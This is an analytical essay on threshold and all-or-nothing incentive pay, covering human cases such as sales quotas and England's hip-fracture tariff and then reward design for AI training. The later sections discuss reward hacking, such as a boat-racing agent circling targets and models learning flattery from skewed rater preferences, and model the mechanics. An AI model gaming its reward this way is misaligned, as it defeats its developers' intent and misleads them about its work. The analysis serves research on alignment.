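The predicted neglect of weak and strong pupils did not appear. In the second year, pupils gained similar amounts whatever their starting scores, under both schemes. Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) likewise found no systematic difference by starting score in any year of the programme. Mbiti and colleagues attribute this to the number of thresholds, which put some pass mark within reach of most pupils. That explanation is reasonable but untested, because the experiment had no group with a single pass mark. None of these three experiments made pay depend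 on success at several tasks together.

### Sales quotas and single pass marks

Sales quotas usually apply to a fixed period, so a seller can also change which period a sale counts toward. Ederer and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that people time their choices to exploit temporarily high rewards. The studies cover salespeople and executives in various industries (Oyer 1998), sellers of business software (Larkin 2014), and airlines (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe 2015).

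As Barron and colleagues' model predicts, a seller just short of an annual quota in December can earn the bonus by bringing forward a January order, without making an extra sale. A seller who has already met the quota, or has no hope of meeting it, would rather save new orders for next year. Sales that bunch around a deadline are therefore good evidence that a quota affects behaviour, but a researcher would need a comparison with similar sellers who had no quota to find out whether sellers worked harder over the year as a whole.

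Targets can also lead people to do work that nobody needs. Schweitzer and colleagues describe how Sears, an American retailer, set difficult goals for its car-repair advisers in the early 1990s. California regulators found that its repair departments had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, and the company's chairman admitted that the goal-setting process had contributed to mistakes. Without a comparison to repair shops that set no targets, the case cannot show how much of the problem the goals caused.

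Mbiti and colleagues cite Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) for the concern that pass marks can encourage teachers to focus on pupils near the mark at the expense of those well above or below it, whose results cannot change the outcome. The Tanzanian results are compatible with this, because a single pass mark leaves many more pupils far from any mark than a series of marks does.

People also game schemes without a threshold. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools by a published weighted sum of several measures. Ederer and colleagues report evidence that schools have cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. A ranking adds competition, so it differs somewhat from linear pay, but the example suggests that replacing a quota with a smooth formula would change how people game the measure more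 than whether they do.

### England's hip-fracture tariff

England's best practice tariff for hip fracture comes much closer to all-or-nothing pay. From April 2010, the National Health Service (NHS) paid hospitals a supplement for a patient only if that patient received every item on a list of recommended care. The list had seven items at first, and the NHS added two memory tests in 2012.

The supplement was £445 per patient in the first year, £890 in the second and £1,335 in the third, when it reached about 20% of the base payment. The NHS lowered the base payment when it introduced the tariff, so hospitals that did not respond were worse off than before. *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs* puts the tariff's share of hospitals' total payment for hip fracture care at 14% in 2011/12.

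Grašič, Villaseñor and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling*, compared about 271,000 patients in England with 15,000 in Wales between April 2008 and March 2015. Welsh hospitals received a lump sum based on their local population and had no supplement to earn, but followed the same clinical guidelines and reported to the same national audit. The estimated effect of the tariff is the improvement in England beyond the improvement in Wales, adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

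| Item of care | England, 2009/10 to 2014/15 | Wales, 2009/10 to 2014/15 | Estimated effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery within 36 hours | 57% to 77% | 60% to 64% | 13 |
| Care shared by surgeon and geriatrician | 5% to 98% | 3% to 22% | 56 |
| Care protocol agreed between specialists | 7% to 97% | 11% to 63% | 24 (weak evidence) |
| Assessment by a geriatrician around the time of surgery | 2% to 90% | 3% to 41% | 43 |
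| Rehabilitation led by a geriatrician | 8% to 97% | 20% to 89% | 17 |
| Prevention of further falls | 64% to 98% | 43% to 68% | 5 (not significant) |
| Bone health assessment | 75% to 98% | 80% to 84% | 23 |
| Memory test before surgery | 63% to 100% | 72% to 92% | 0 (not significant) |
| All items required at the time | 1% to 67% | 0% to 1% | 53 |

The second memory test is missing because the audit did not record it before 2011. The effects are averages over the years after the tariff began, so they differ from the changes between the first and last years. For the full list, the effect was 27 points in the first year, 47 in the second and 61 from the third year on.

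The share of patients who received every item exaggerates the change in care, because it stays near zero until almost every item is common. By 2014/15, six of the eight items each reached more than 60% of Welsh patients, yet only 1% of patients received all eight. When the items are counted separately, the average English patient received about two more than expected from the Welsh trend. That is still a large improvement for a hospital payment scheme, since reviews of such schemes generally find modest effects.

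The gains were greatest for items that need a geriatrician, a specialist in the care of older people. Even before the tariff, English patients who received one of these items were more likely to receive the others. Grašič and colleagues see this as support for synergies, meaning that a geriatrician already treating a patient could provide further items at little extra cost. The items would then be complements in the hospital's cost.

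Some of the recorded improvement may not reflect better care. Grašič and colleagues count an item as missed if its record is blank, and *The Introduction of a Multidisciplinary Hip Fracture Pathway to Optimise Patient Care* notes that hospitals had to submit audit data to earn the tariff. In Wales, recorded rehabilitation led by a geriatrician rose from 20% to 76% in one year although Wales paid no supplement, which looks more like a change in record-keeping than in care. Comparing England with Wales removes any improvement in records that the two countries shared, but not the effect of any extra effort English hospitals may have put into forms worth hundreds of pounds each.

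But better records cannot be the whole explanation. Grašič and colleagues cite work by Neuburger and colleagues that found a large increase in the number of geriatricians in English hospitals after the tariff began, and hospitals would hardly have needed more specialists just to keep better records.

The comparison is also limited because at most 13 Welsh hospitals took part, and any other change that affected only England in 2010 would look like an effect of the tariff. Grašič and colleagues checked that the two countries followed similar trends beforehand, but this check is weak for the full list, because almost no patients in either country received it.

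The study also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the all-or-nothing rule. By 2014/15, English hospitals provided every item except prompt surgery to at least 90% of patients, while provision in Welsh hospitals remained uneven. Grašič and colleagues think the all-or-nothing rule probably explains this difference, but separate bonuses for each item could also have produced it by raising the items with the most room to improve. England did reward stroke care item by item, but they mention that scheme only as a contrast in their theory.

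### Hospitals that miss one item

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a hospital may provide none of the items because one is too expensive. Suppose a hospital can earn either a joint payment of £100 for providing two items or separate payments of £50 for each. If the items cost it £30 and £60, it provides only the first under separate payments but both under the joint payment. If the second item costs £90 instead, it still provides the first under separate payments but provides neither under the joint payment. Grašič and colleagues' model includes both kinds of hospital, so the overall effect on care depends on how many there are of each.

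A hospital may also stop trying when it misses an item early in a patient's stay. Surgery is due within 36 hours, so the hospital may know that it has lost the supplement while rehabilitation and fall prevention are still to come. *Achieving hip fracture surgery within 36 hours* cites an audit in which only 71.4% of patients had surgery in time and hospitals lost £15.9 million in supplements as a result.

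Grašič and colleagues found that, in both countries, patients who missed an item before surgery were about 14 percentage points less likely to receive all the later ones. If losing the supplement had discouraged English hospitals, the drop should have been larger in England, but it was 1.5 points smaller, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The paper's abstract and results report no sign of English hospitals giving up, although one sentence in the introduction implies the opposite.

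This is reassuring about hospitals, but it is weaker evidence about an individual who sees each result and keeps the bonus. Grašič and colleagues suggest that staff may not know that a colleague has missed an earlier item. For example, a physiotherapist who helps a patient avoid another fall may not know when the surgery took place. Hospital doctors also earn a salary, so the lost supplement does not reduce their pay, and they have professional reasons to complete a patient's care.

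The share of patients who received the full list levelled off at about two-thirds. Over the whole study, patients with severe disease that constantly threatened their lives were about 15 percentage points less likely to receive it than healthy patients. This may be because hospitals gave up on patients who were unlikely to qualify, or because some very ill patients had to wait for surgery for medical reasons.

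### Deaths after hip fracture

The best evidence on deaths comes from a comparison with Scotland by Metcalfe and colleagues. According to Grašič and colleagues, it found that the tariff reduced the share of patients who died within 30 days by 1.7 percentage points between 2010 and 2016. That share was about 8% around the time the tariff began, so the tariff would have prevented roughly one in five of these deaths.

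Metcalfe and colleagues did not examine whether patients received the items on the list, and Scotland does not take part in the audit that England and Wales share. Grašič and colleagues measured whether patients received the items but did not measure deaths. The two studies complement each other well, but neither covers every step from the supplement to better care to fewer deaths.

Before-and-after figures are harder to interpret. *Inequalities in use of total hip arthroplasty for hip fracture* reports that deaths within 30 days fell from 10.9% in 2007 to 8.5% in 2011. That period starts three years before the tariff and includes the launch of the national audit and new clinical guidance. *Mortality Following Distal Femur Fractures Versus Proximal Femur Fractures in Elderly Population* credits the tariff and related changes in care with a fall from 8.3% in 2009 to 6.1% in 2018. The two series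 do not match, since the second has a lower rate for 2009 than the first has for 2011. Neither paper compares these rates with those of patients elsewhere.

### From single quotas to linked tasks

In the word games, the researchers knew both the true and the reported results, but students had little scope to work harder. The hospital records cover years of real work for large sums, but true performance can only be inferred from staff numbers and deaths. The Tanzanian experiment largely avoids both problems because it combines real jobs with random assignment and a second test. It is therefore the strongest evidence that threshold pay can raise true output, although it tested separate bonuses.

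People just short of a threshold are probably tempted to lie whether their pay depends on one measure or several. For a student with eight words, as for a hospital that has provided eight of nine items, one more entry on a form earns the whole bonus. Grašič and colleagues could not look for false entries, since they had only the hospitals' audit records. Shifting results between periods, as a seller can by moving an order from January to December, is less of a concern for the tariff, because a hospital cannot use extra care for one patient to make up for an item that another missed.

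Studies of single quotas provide little evidence on the main argument for all-or-nothing pay, that it stops an agent from neglecting one task for another. A student who only has to make words has no second task to neglect. The tariff is more relevant, and English hospitals did improve most on items they had rarely provided. However, the largest gains were for items that a geriatrician can provide together. Prompt surgery, which depends on surgeons and operating theatres, improved by only 13 points, and by 2014/15 it was the item hospitals missed most often.

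The tariff has not tested the fragility that Bond and Gomes described either, in which a small change in circumstances makes effort collapse. The NHS raised the supplement in the second and third years, so the study does not show what hospitals would do if the supplement no longer covered their costs. Hospitals responded quickly to the original £445, which suggests that the supplement was still well above many hospitals' costs when it reached £1,335.

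## Theory for learned agents: which assumptions still hold

A hospital that earns England's hip-fracture supplement can spend it, and the NHS then has less money for other things. A learned agent's reward is often just a number. If a maintenance company trains its own AI system to diagnose lift faults and write repair logs, the training process uses the reward to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the reward involves no payment. If it buys the system instead, it pays a supplier that has costs, other customers and a bank balance.

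The assumptions behind threshold pay apply very differently to training an agent than to buying an agent's work. The two are easy to confuse because in both, the principal sets a rule that turns measured results into something the agent pursues.

| Assumption in the contract models | Training a system | Buying one from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | No real floor, since rewards can be negative | Holds if the supplier cannot pay fines or will not accept them |
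| Rent | None, since a larger reward costs nothing | Returns if the floor binds |
| Risk aversion | Usually none, since training aims at average reward | Likely for a small supplier, less so for a large one |
| Choice to leave | None | The supplier can refuse the job |
| Known actions | Doubtful, since training can find behaviour nobody foresaw | Doubtful, since the supplier may know shortcuts the buyer does not |
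| Known effort cost | The developer sets any penalty for effort | The supplier usually knows its costs better than the buyer |
| Foresight | Not needed, since the system learns from rewards it has received | The supplier reads the contract and plans ahead |

In the two-task example, all-or-nothing pay reduced the principal's average bill from £4.00 to £2.67. Reward points cost a developer nothing, whether the agent gets 2.5 for each success or 4.17 only when both tasks succeed. The main reason for threshold pay therefore does not apply in training, and neither does Laux's reason for giving several tasks to one agent, which was also to save rent.

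The pay floor usually doesn't matter in training either. Fining the lift technician £25 for a failure and paying £25 for a success gave the same incentive as a £50 bonus, but without the rent. For a learned agent, the two schemes are usually equivalent, because only the differences between rewards determine which behaviour scores best. An exception is a system that can choose when to stop, since adding or subtracting a fixed number of points at each step could lead it to drag out a task or cut it short.

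A system that is not risk-averse does not need the compensation that a person would need under the ten-task contract for a reward that is rarely earned. Training it is difficult, however, because it has little to learn from until it reaches the threshold.

### Dividing effort when reward is free

All-or-nothing reward can still change how a system divides its effort. Suppose a system has ten units of effort for each job, perhaps because the amount of text it can generate is limited. Each unit raises either the chance of a correct diagnosis by 9 percentage points or the chance of a usable log by 6.

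| Reward | Effort on diagnosis, log | Chance that both succeed | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each success | 10, 0 | 0% | 0.90 |
| One point only if both succeed | 5, 5 | 13.5% | 0.75 |

With separate rewards, the system puts all its effort into the diagnosis, where effort achieves more. Raising the reward for the log does not lead to a balanced split. At 1.5 points the system is indifferent between the tasks, and above that it writes only logs. An all-or-nothing reward leads to an even split because effort on one task is wasted without some effort on the other. This is MacDonald and Marx's argument for making an agent see tasks as complements, and it does not depend on rent.

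The size of the reward makes no difference here because the system uses all its effort anyway, so ten points for two successes would have the same effect as one point. All-or-nothing reward is less necessary if each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, since separate rewards can then also balance effort across the tasks.

The even split reduces the average number of successes, so the developer does not always want it. All-or-nothing reward is right if a diagnosis without a log is worth nothing, but if each success has its own value, the developer should reward each one. Since there is no rent to save, the obvious starting point is to make the reward match the value of the result.

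*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reaches the same starting point from contract theory. It compares selling a project to the agent, as when the technician buys the maintenance business, to giving a robot the true human utility function. Rent arises in the human case because the agent lacks the savings to buy the project. A robot needs no savings to receive its reward function, so this source of rent is absent.

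A reward that matches value also protects against behaviour the developer did not foresee. In Carroll's model, linear pay limits the damage because the principal and agent share the output. A developer does not have to share the output, so the reward can equal its full value. Any unforeseen behaviour with a higher average reward is then also better for the developer. This holds for any shape of reward, including all-or-nothing, but only if the grader measures the value correctly.

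### Reward as an incomplete contract

Measuring value correctly is usually the hard part. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract, which does not cover every situation. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling targets without finishing the race.

The reasons contracts are incomplete mostly apply to reward design too. Contract writers and reward designers fail to think of every case, and may decide that covering another one is not worth the effort. Just as courts cannot enforce terms they cannot verify, developers cannot use rewards that existing training methods cannot implement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best imperfect reward.

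A human agent arrives with their own interests, while an AI system's goal is chosen by its designer. A conflict can still arise if the designer trains the system on a reward that differs from what people want.

A human agent can also fill in some of the gaps in a contract. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention one, because they expect to be blamed or billed for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. An all-or-nothing reward could include keeping the vase intact as one of its conditions, but only if the designer thought of vases beforehand.

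Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work that strongly rewarding a measurable task can worsen performance on one that is hard to measure. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for helping traffic to flow. The best reward for speed may therefore be weaker than the developer could make it, or even zero.

However, the strength of a reward affects the best behaviour only when the reward competes with something else, such as a reward for another task, a penalty for effort, or a penalty for moving away from how the system behaved before training. If training rewards only speed, halving the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

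### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize the multi-task lesson for AI systems. They start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny: outputs have several qualities, evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to evaluation, and its resources are limited. A fifth axiom, about tools, is used only for a later result.

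Let *w*ᵢ be the value of quality *i* to the principal and *r*ᵢ its weight in the reward. The system acts partly on the reward and partly on the principal's true objective, and λ is the share that comes from the reward. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each measured quality:

$$D_i=\frac{\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i}{w_i}$$

An unmeasured quality has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest value. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than is ideal and generally get less. In their proof, if the system put more than the ideal effort into the quality with the lowest index, its other weights would lead it to exceed the ideal on every other quality too, which would take more effort than it has.

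They argue that developers could calculate the index before releasing a system, because they can inspect a reward model in a way that employers cannot inspect a human judge. For example, if human raters prefer pleasing wrong answers to uncomfortable right ones, the reward gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the index predicts flattery.

The proof about unmeasured qualities is sound within the model, but the index is less reliable than Wang and Huang claim. They state that a measured quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, λ is 0.5, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The reward weights on the first two qualities are 1.1 and 10, and the third is unmeasured.

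| Quality | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, measured | 1.05 | 33% | 3.5% |
| Second, measured | 5.5 | 33% | 95.7% |
| Third, unmeasured | 0.5 | 33% | 0.8% |

The first quality has an index above 1 but loses almost all its effort to the second. In this example, the index correctly ranks the qualities from most to least favoured, but a developer who used 1 as the dividing line would miss this loss.

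The results also assume, beyond the axioms, that the system behaves as if it were dividing a fixed budget of effort in the best way for its objective. Because a system in this model always uses its full budget, the model cannot represent the collapse of effort that Bond and Gomes found under threshold pay, or a system that stops trying because one task has already failed.

Hard thresholds create a further difficulty. For rewards that are not simple weighted sums, Wang and Huang replace each weight with a local slope, which is how much the reward changes per small improvement in the result. Under a hard threshold, that slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Suppose one measured and one unmeasured quality have equal value, λ is again 0.5, and the system has ten units of effort.

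| Reward for the measured quality | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Linear, with a weight of 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Pass mark that takes 4 units to reach | 5 | 5 |
| Pass mark that takes 8 units to reach | 8 | 2 |

A low pass mark causes no distortion, because the system would reach it anyway and gains nothing by going further. With the high pass mark, even a modest reward draws effort away from the unmeasured quality. This difference can't be predicted from the slopes, which are zero at the even split under both pass marks. If the grader makes random errors, the chance of passing has a nonzero slope, but a slope describes only the effect of small changes, and a system may gain most from a large change.

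In the first row of the table, the system divides its effort ideally with no reward, because the rest of its objective already matches the principal's. The system resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who works well for a fixed wage. The model can explain how a reward distorts good behaviour, but not why a developer needs the reward.

Wang and Huang also argue that distortion gets worse as a system gains tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 qualities and forty create at least 820. If an evaluation covers five qualities per tool, its coverage would fall from 91% to 24%. This is a plausible reason for concern, although the count weights trivial and serious interactions equally.

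A finished job can pass an all-or-nothing test while something the test doesn't measure has gone wrong, so the test may not avoid the problem, even though the job succeeds only if the tools work together. This is a better objection than Wang and Huang's, which is that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback. The system in their main model also maximises a single weighted sum, and they count every measured quality in that sum as covered.

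*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* is a preprint with no experiments, and Wang and Huang leave testing its predictions to future work. It explains clearly why unmeasured qualities are at risk, but does not yet provide a tested way to calculate how large that risk is.

### A threshold without rent

A threshold can also be the best reward for a reason unrelated to rent. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the designer of the reward moves first and a language model responds. The model's objective is a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Developers use such penalties to keep a model's language fluent and to limit gaming of the reward.

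If *ρ*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives response *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the new probability is

$$\rho(y)\propto\rho_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A reward that matches the user's preferences is no longer the best one, because the penalty preserves some of the original model's behavior. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If β is 1 and the rewards equal those values, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3, which exaggerate the difference, raise this to 69%.

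Unlimited exaggeration would lead to gaming or incoherent text, so Wang and colleagues restrict the reward to between zero and a maximum. They prove that the best reward then has a threshold. Responses whose value to the user is below the threshold get zero, and those above it get the maximum. Slightly raising the reward for one response makes that response more common and all others less common, which helps the user only if the response is better than the model's average. The designer should therefore give every above-average response the maximum reward and the rest zero.

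The threshold is thus the average value the model delivers after responding to the reward. Whether partial success should earn anything depends on how good the model is. Suppose two successes are worth 10 to the user, one is worth 5 and none is worth 0. The original model succeeds at both tasks 10% of the time and at only one 40% of the time. The maximum reward makes a response 20 times as likely relative to an unrewarded one.

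| Reward | Two successes | Exactly one success | No success | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 50% | 3.0 |
| Maximum for two, half for one | 47% | 42% | 12% | 6.7 |
| Maximum for two, nothing for one | 69% | 14% | 17% | 7.6 |
| Maximum for one or two | 19% | 76% | 5% | 5.7 |

All-or-nothing reward is best here, even though one success is worth half as much as two. Suppose a weaker model has two successes only 0.1% of the time and one success 10% of the time. All-or-nothing reward produces an average value of 0.7, while giving the full reward for either one or two successes produces 3.5. One success is well above average for this model, so it should earn the full reward. A developer who follows this logic would start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

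The reward limits that Wang and colleagues compare to limited liability resemble it only partly. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the floor at zero has no effect of its own. The effect comes from the distance between the lowest and highest reward. The result is closer to contract models in which a cap on pay leads to a fixed prize.

In practice, Wang and colleagues found the hard threshold too sensitive, because a tiny change in a response's score could flip its reward. They replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve and used that to steer two language models of about 8 billion parameters as they generated text. In one test, the average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.26 with the ordinary reward and 3.40 with the S-shaped reward. The S-shaped reward also gave the highest average score in the other settings they report.

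The same scoring model guided the responses and graded them in these comparisons, so Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of responses. On average, GPT-4 rated their method's response at least as good as the ordinary method's about 67% of the time. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also reach it if they tied in a third of comparisons. The tests used one overall score and did not update the models' weights, so they provide little evidence about training a system on several separate tasks.

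### Rewards given in a prompt

A developer can also steer a model by describing the goal in a prompt. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* treats the prompt as a reward function and the allowed computing time as a fixed budget. The prompt can refer only to broad features of the output, not to every detail the developer cares about.

Suppose a designer wants a reading list that is half machine learning and half economics. A paper on just one subject adds 1 to that subject's score, while a paper on their overlap adds 0.6 to each. If the prompt rewards both subjects equally, the language model will list only overlap papers, since each adds 1.2. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* shows, for an example with these numbers, that no reward allowed in its framework can make a single agent produce the desired mixture. The designer can instead ask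 one copy of the language model for machine learning papers and another for economics papers, then combine the lists.

This framework does not cover a pass mark on each subject, because it requires at least one feature for which any improvement raises the reward. Once a list has passed on both subjects, no further improvement raises the reward. Pass marks would also help only a little. If the list has room for ten papers and must score 5 on each subject, five papers on each would pass, but so would nine overlap papers. Both lists would earn the same reward, so the reward would not favor the mixture the designer wants.

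Copies of a model earn no rent, so splitting the tasks between them loses none of the saving that Laux found. The designer still has to combine the results, which is easy for two reading lists but harder for a log and a diagnosis that must describe the same fault.

### Buying a trained system

Money matters again when the principal hires a firm. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that buys a system for deciding which patients to admit. The supplier can save money by labelling only part of the training data or by using cheap, inaccurate labels. The hospital cannot see this, but it can test the finished system on its own cases and base the payment on the number of correct answers.

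In their model, payments cannot be negative or exceed the buyer's budget, and the supplier's effort is the number of training examples it uses. The buyer wants the most accurate system its budget can secure, so it looks for the contract with the smallest maximum payment, whereas the earlier models minimised average pay.

If the supplier has only two options, a small or a large set of training data, the best contract pays the full budget for every result that is at least as likely with the large set as with the small one, and nothing for any other result. With costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and probabilities *f*₁(*j*) and *f*₂(*j*) for each result *j*, the budget required is

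$$B=\frac{c_2-c_1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\left|f_2(j)-f_1(j)\right|}$$

In the earlier single-task example, effort costs £3 and output is £0, £10, £20 or £30. Dividing the effort cost by the denominator, 0.4, gives the minimum budget of £7.50, which the buyer pays for an output of £20 or more. The contract with the lowest average pay is a £10 bonus for an output of £30. A buyer whose budget is too small for that bonus therefore sets the lower threshold and leaves the supplier a rent of £2.25 instead of £1.

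Saig and colleagues show that when a supplier chooses between two training-set sizes, the best contract is a threshold on accuracy if a more accurate result is stronger evidence of the larger set. With more than two sizes, this condition is not enough, and they construct an example where the best contract is not a threshold. They prove that a threshold is best if the chance of passing also rises by less and less as the supplier spends more. In tests on real records of how accuracy improves with more data, more than 85% of the best contracts were thresholds. Restricting the buyer to simple contracts generally raised the required budget by less than 1%.

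The model has one measure of accuracy, but the same objective can be applied to several tasks. In the example with two unrelated tasks, all-or-nothing pay has both the lowest average payment and the lowest maximum payment. With ten tasks, minimizing the average payment conflicts with minimizing the maximum.

| Contract for ten tasks | Largest payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bonuses | £25.00 | £20.00 |
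| Bonus for ten successes | £93.22 | £10.01 |
| Bonus for at least seven successes | £14.19 | £12.48 |

A buyer that could promise £93 would prefer to require ten successes. A buyer with a budget of £15 could not afford that contract, but could still get effort on all ten tasks with a pass mark of seven. So when there are many tasks, a limited budget is a reason to choose threshold pay, but not all-or-nothing pay.

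The case for a threshold also depends on the supplier's finances. A large AI company may be able to accept fines or pay a deposit. The buyer can then recover the rent and has less reason to prefer a threshold. A small supplier with little cash is closer to what the models assume. The case also depends on the buyer's goal. Saig and colleagues note that concurrent work by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assumed a buyer who weighs accuracy against payment, without a fixed budget, and found that linear contracts were approximately optimal.

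A contract that expects slightly too much of the supplier can remove the incentive to make an effort. Saig and colleagues studied buyers who estimate from a small trial how much accuracy will improve with more data. The accuracy of the purchased system fell gradually when the estimate was too low, but sharply when it was even slightly too high, because the supplier's best response was then to use as little data as possible. In the single-task example, suppose effort raises the chance of an output of £20 or more to 69% instead of the expected 70%. The £7.50 bonus then adds only £2.93 to the supplier's average pay, less than the £3 cost of effort. A careful buyer would offer more than the minimum bonus or base the contract on a cautious estimate.

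The supplier in this model can cut corners only by using less data. A real supplier might also obtain the test cases or train the system on very similar ones. Saig and colleagues partly avoid this by having the buyer test on its own data, but they do not analyse a supplier that games the test. The threshold result therefore applies most clearly when the buyer can keep its test cases secret.

The supplier may also misjudge its chances of success. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, study an agent with mistaken beliefs about what its actions will achieve. In the two-task example, suppose a supplier believes that hard work succeeds 90% of the time on each task, but the true figure is 80%. An all-or-nothing bonus of £3.08 is then enough to motivate it, instead of £4.17. The average payment is £1.97, slightly less than the £2 the work costs.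 Once the supplier discovers the true odds, it will neglect both tasks.

Yılmaz and colleagues found a similar gap between expected and actual pay in small simulations where the principal knew the true odds and also knew what the agent mistakenly believed them to be. The principal promised this agent more money in total than it promised an agent with correct beliefs, but paid out less and ended up better off. This is possible because the principal can tie pay to a result that the agent considers likely but that rarely happens.

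A principal who does not know the agent's beliefs has to infer them from its choices. Yılmaz and colleagues simulated this too and found that even small errors in the inferred beliefs could be expensive. They also assume that the principal knows the cost of each action and can see which one the agent takes. A company that buys an AI system usually doesn't know how much data the supplier used or what the data cost.

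## Training experiments with all-or-nothing rewards

A language model in training learns only from the scores of answers it has already written, so it does not estimate its chance of earning a bonus beforehand, as a supplier can before signing a contract. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a model by comparing the scores of several answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made this method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that GRPO now underlies most open reasoning models.

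For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The method then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward is from the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the successful answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

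### When every answer fails

Suppose a job has five subtasks, and the model passes each one half the time, independently of the others. It passes all five in 1 answer out of 32, or about 3%. A group of eight answers has a (31/32)⁸, or 78%, chance of containing no such answer, in which case all-or-nothing reward gives no signal.

| Reward rule | Groups of eight with no signal | Most an answer can earn if it fails the fifth subtask |
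|---|---|---|
| Full reward for all five subtasks | 78% | nothing |
| Full reward for at least four | 19% | full reward |
| Full reward for at least three | 0.8% | full reward |
| One-fifth of the reward for each subtask | 0.02% | 80% of the reward |

Every rule that provides more signal than all-or-nothing reward also rewards answers that neglect a subtask. This matters most when one subtask is much harder than the others. Suppose the model passes the fifth subtask only 2% of the time. With a separate reward for each subtask, the fifth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores, so early in training the model learns almost entirely from the other four. All-or-nothing reward does not reward neglect, but it leaves 99% of groups with no success to learn from.

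Partial credit could still lead to full success sooner. Once the model always passes the four easy subtasks, only the fifth makes rewards vary, and 15% of groups provide a training signal under either rule. With all-or-nothing reward, the model may never reach that point. But under partial credit, learning the easy subtasks could make the model less likely to attempt the hard one.

A developer could also start with a pass mark of three and raise it over time, as Wang and colleagues' result suggests. In the original example, all-or-nothing reward becomes much more informative once the model passes each subtask 70% of the time, because only 23% of groups then give no signal. At 98%, that share rises back to 45%, because in many groups all eight answers are perfect.

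### How this differs from fragile contracts

The missing training signal when every attempt fails resembles the fragility of all-or-nothing contracts, where a small rise in the agent's costs can end effort on every task. In both cases, a job that is slightly too hard can leave the agent with no useful incentive. But a person stops working because they expect that the bonus won't be worth the effort. A model in training makes no such prediction, and a group of failures leaves it unchanged except for updates from other prompts.

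The remedies also differ, because a larger bonus can persuade a person to start working again, but a larger reward does nothing for a group in which no answer earns it. Even when an answer succeeds, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a reward of 100 has the same effect as a reward of 1. The loss of signal is also gradual. If the chance of passing each subtask falls from 50% to 40%, the share of groups without a signal rises from 78% to 92%, and the model can still learn from a lucky success.

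A developer can let a model anticipate a reward more as a person would by stating the pay rule in its instructions, for example that it will earn $100 only if all five subtasks pass. The model may respond on its first attempt, because it was trained on human writing about how people react to bonuses. This kind of experiment tests how the model interprets a sentence about pay, and two wordings of the same rule could produce different behaviour. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It therefore can't show which reward would produce the better model through training, where the model need not be told the rule.

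### Discarding uniform groups

One response to the missing signal is to discard groups of answers that all earn the same reward. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the system discarded every problem for which all 16 were correct or all 16 were wrong. It kept sampling new problems until it had a full batch with both correct and wrong answers to each problem.

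Ordinary GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Four changes, mostly to how training treats long answers and unlikely words, raised this to 42%, and adding the filter raised it to 50%. The filter required generating more answers, but training took fewer steps and no more time overall. Because the filter was added last, its eight-point gain may depend on the other changes. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so eight points is between two and three problems.

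Yu and colleagues were mainly concerned with problems that had become too easy, because the share solved on every attempt kept rising during training. For problems that are too hard, the filter avoids computing a useless update but produces no successes. In the five-subtask example, the system would need to generate about 36 answers for each group of eight it kept. If the fifth subtask passed only 2% of the time, it would need about 800.

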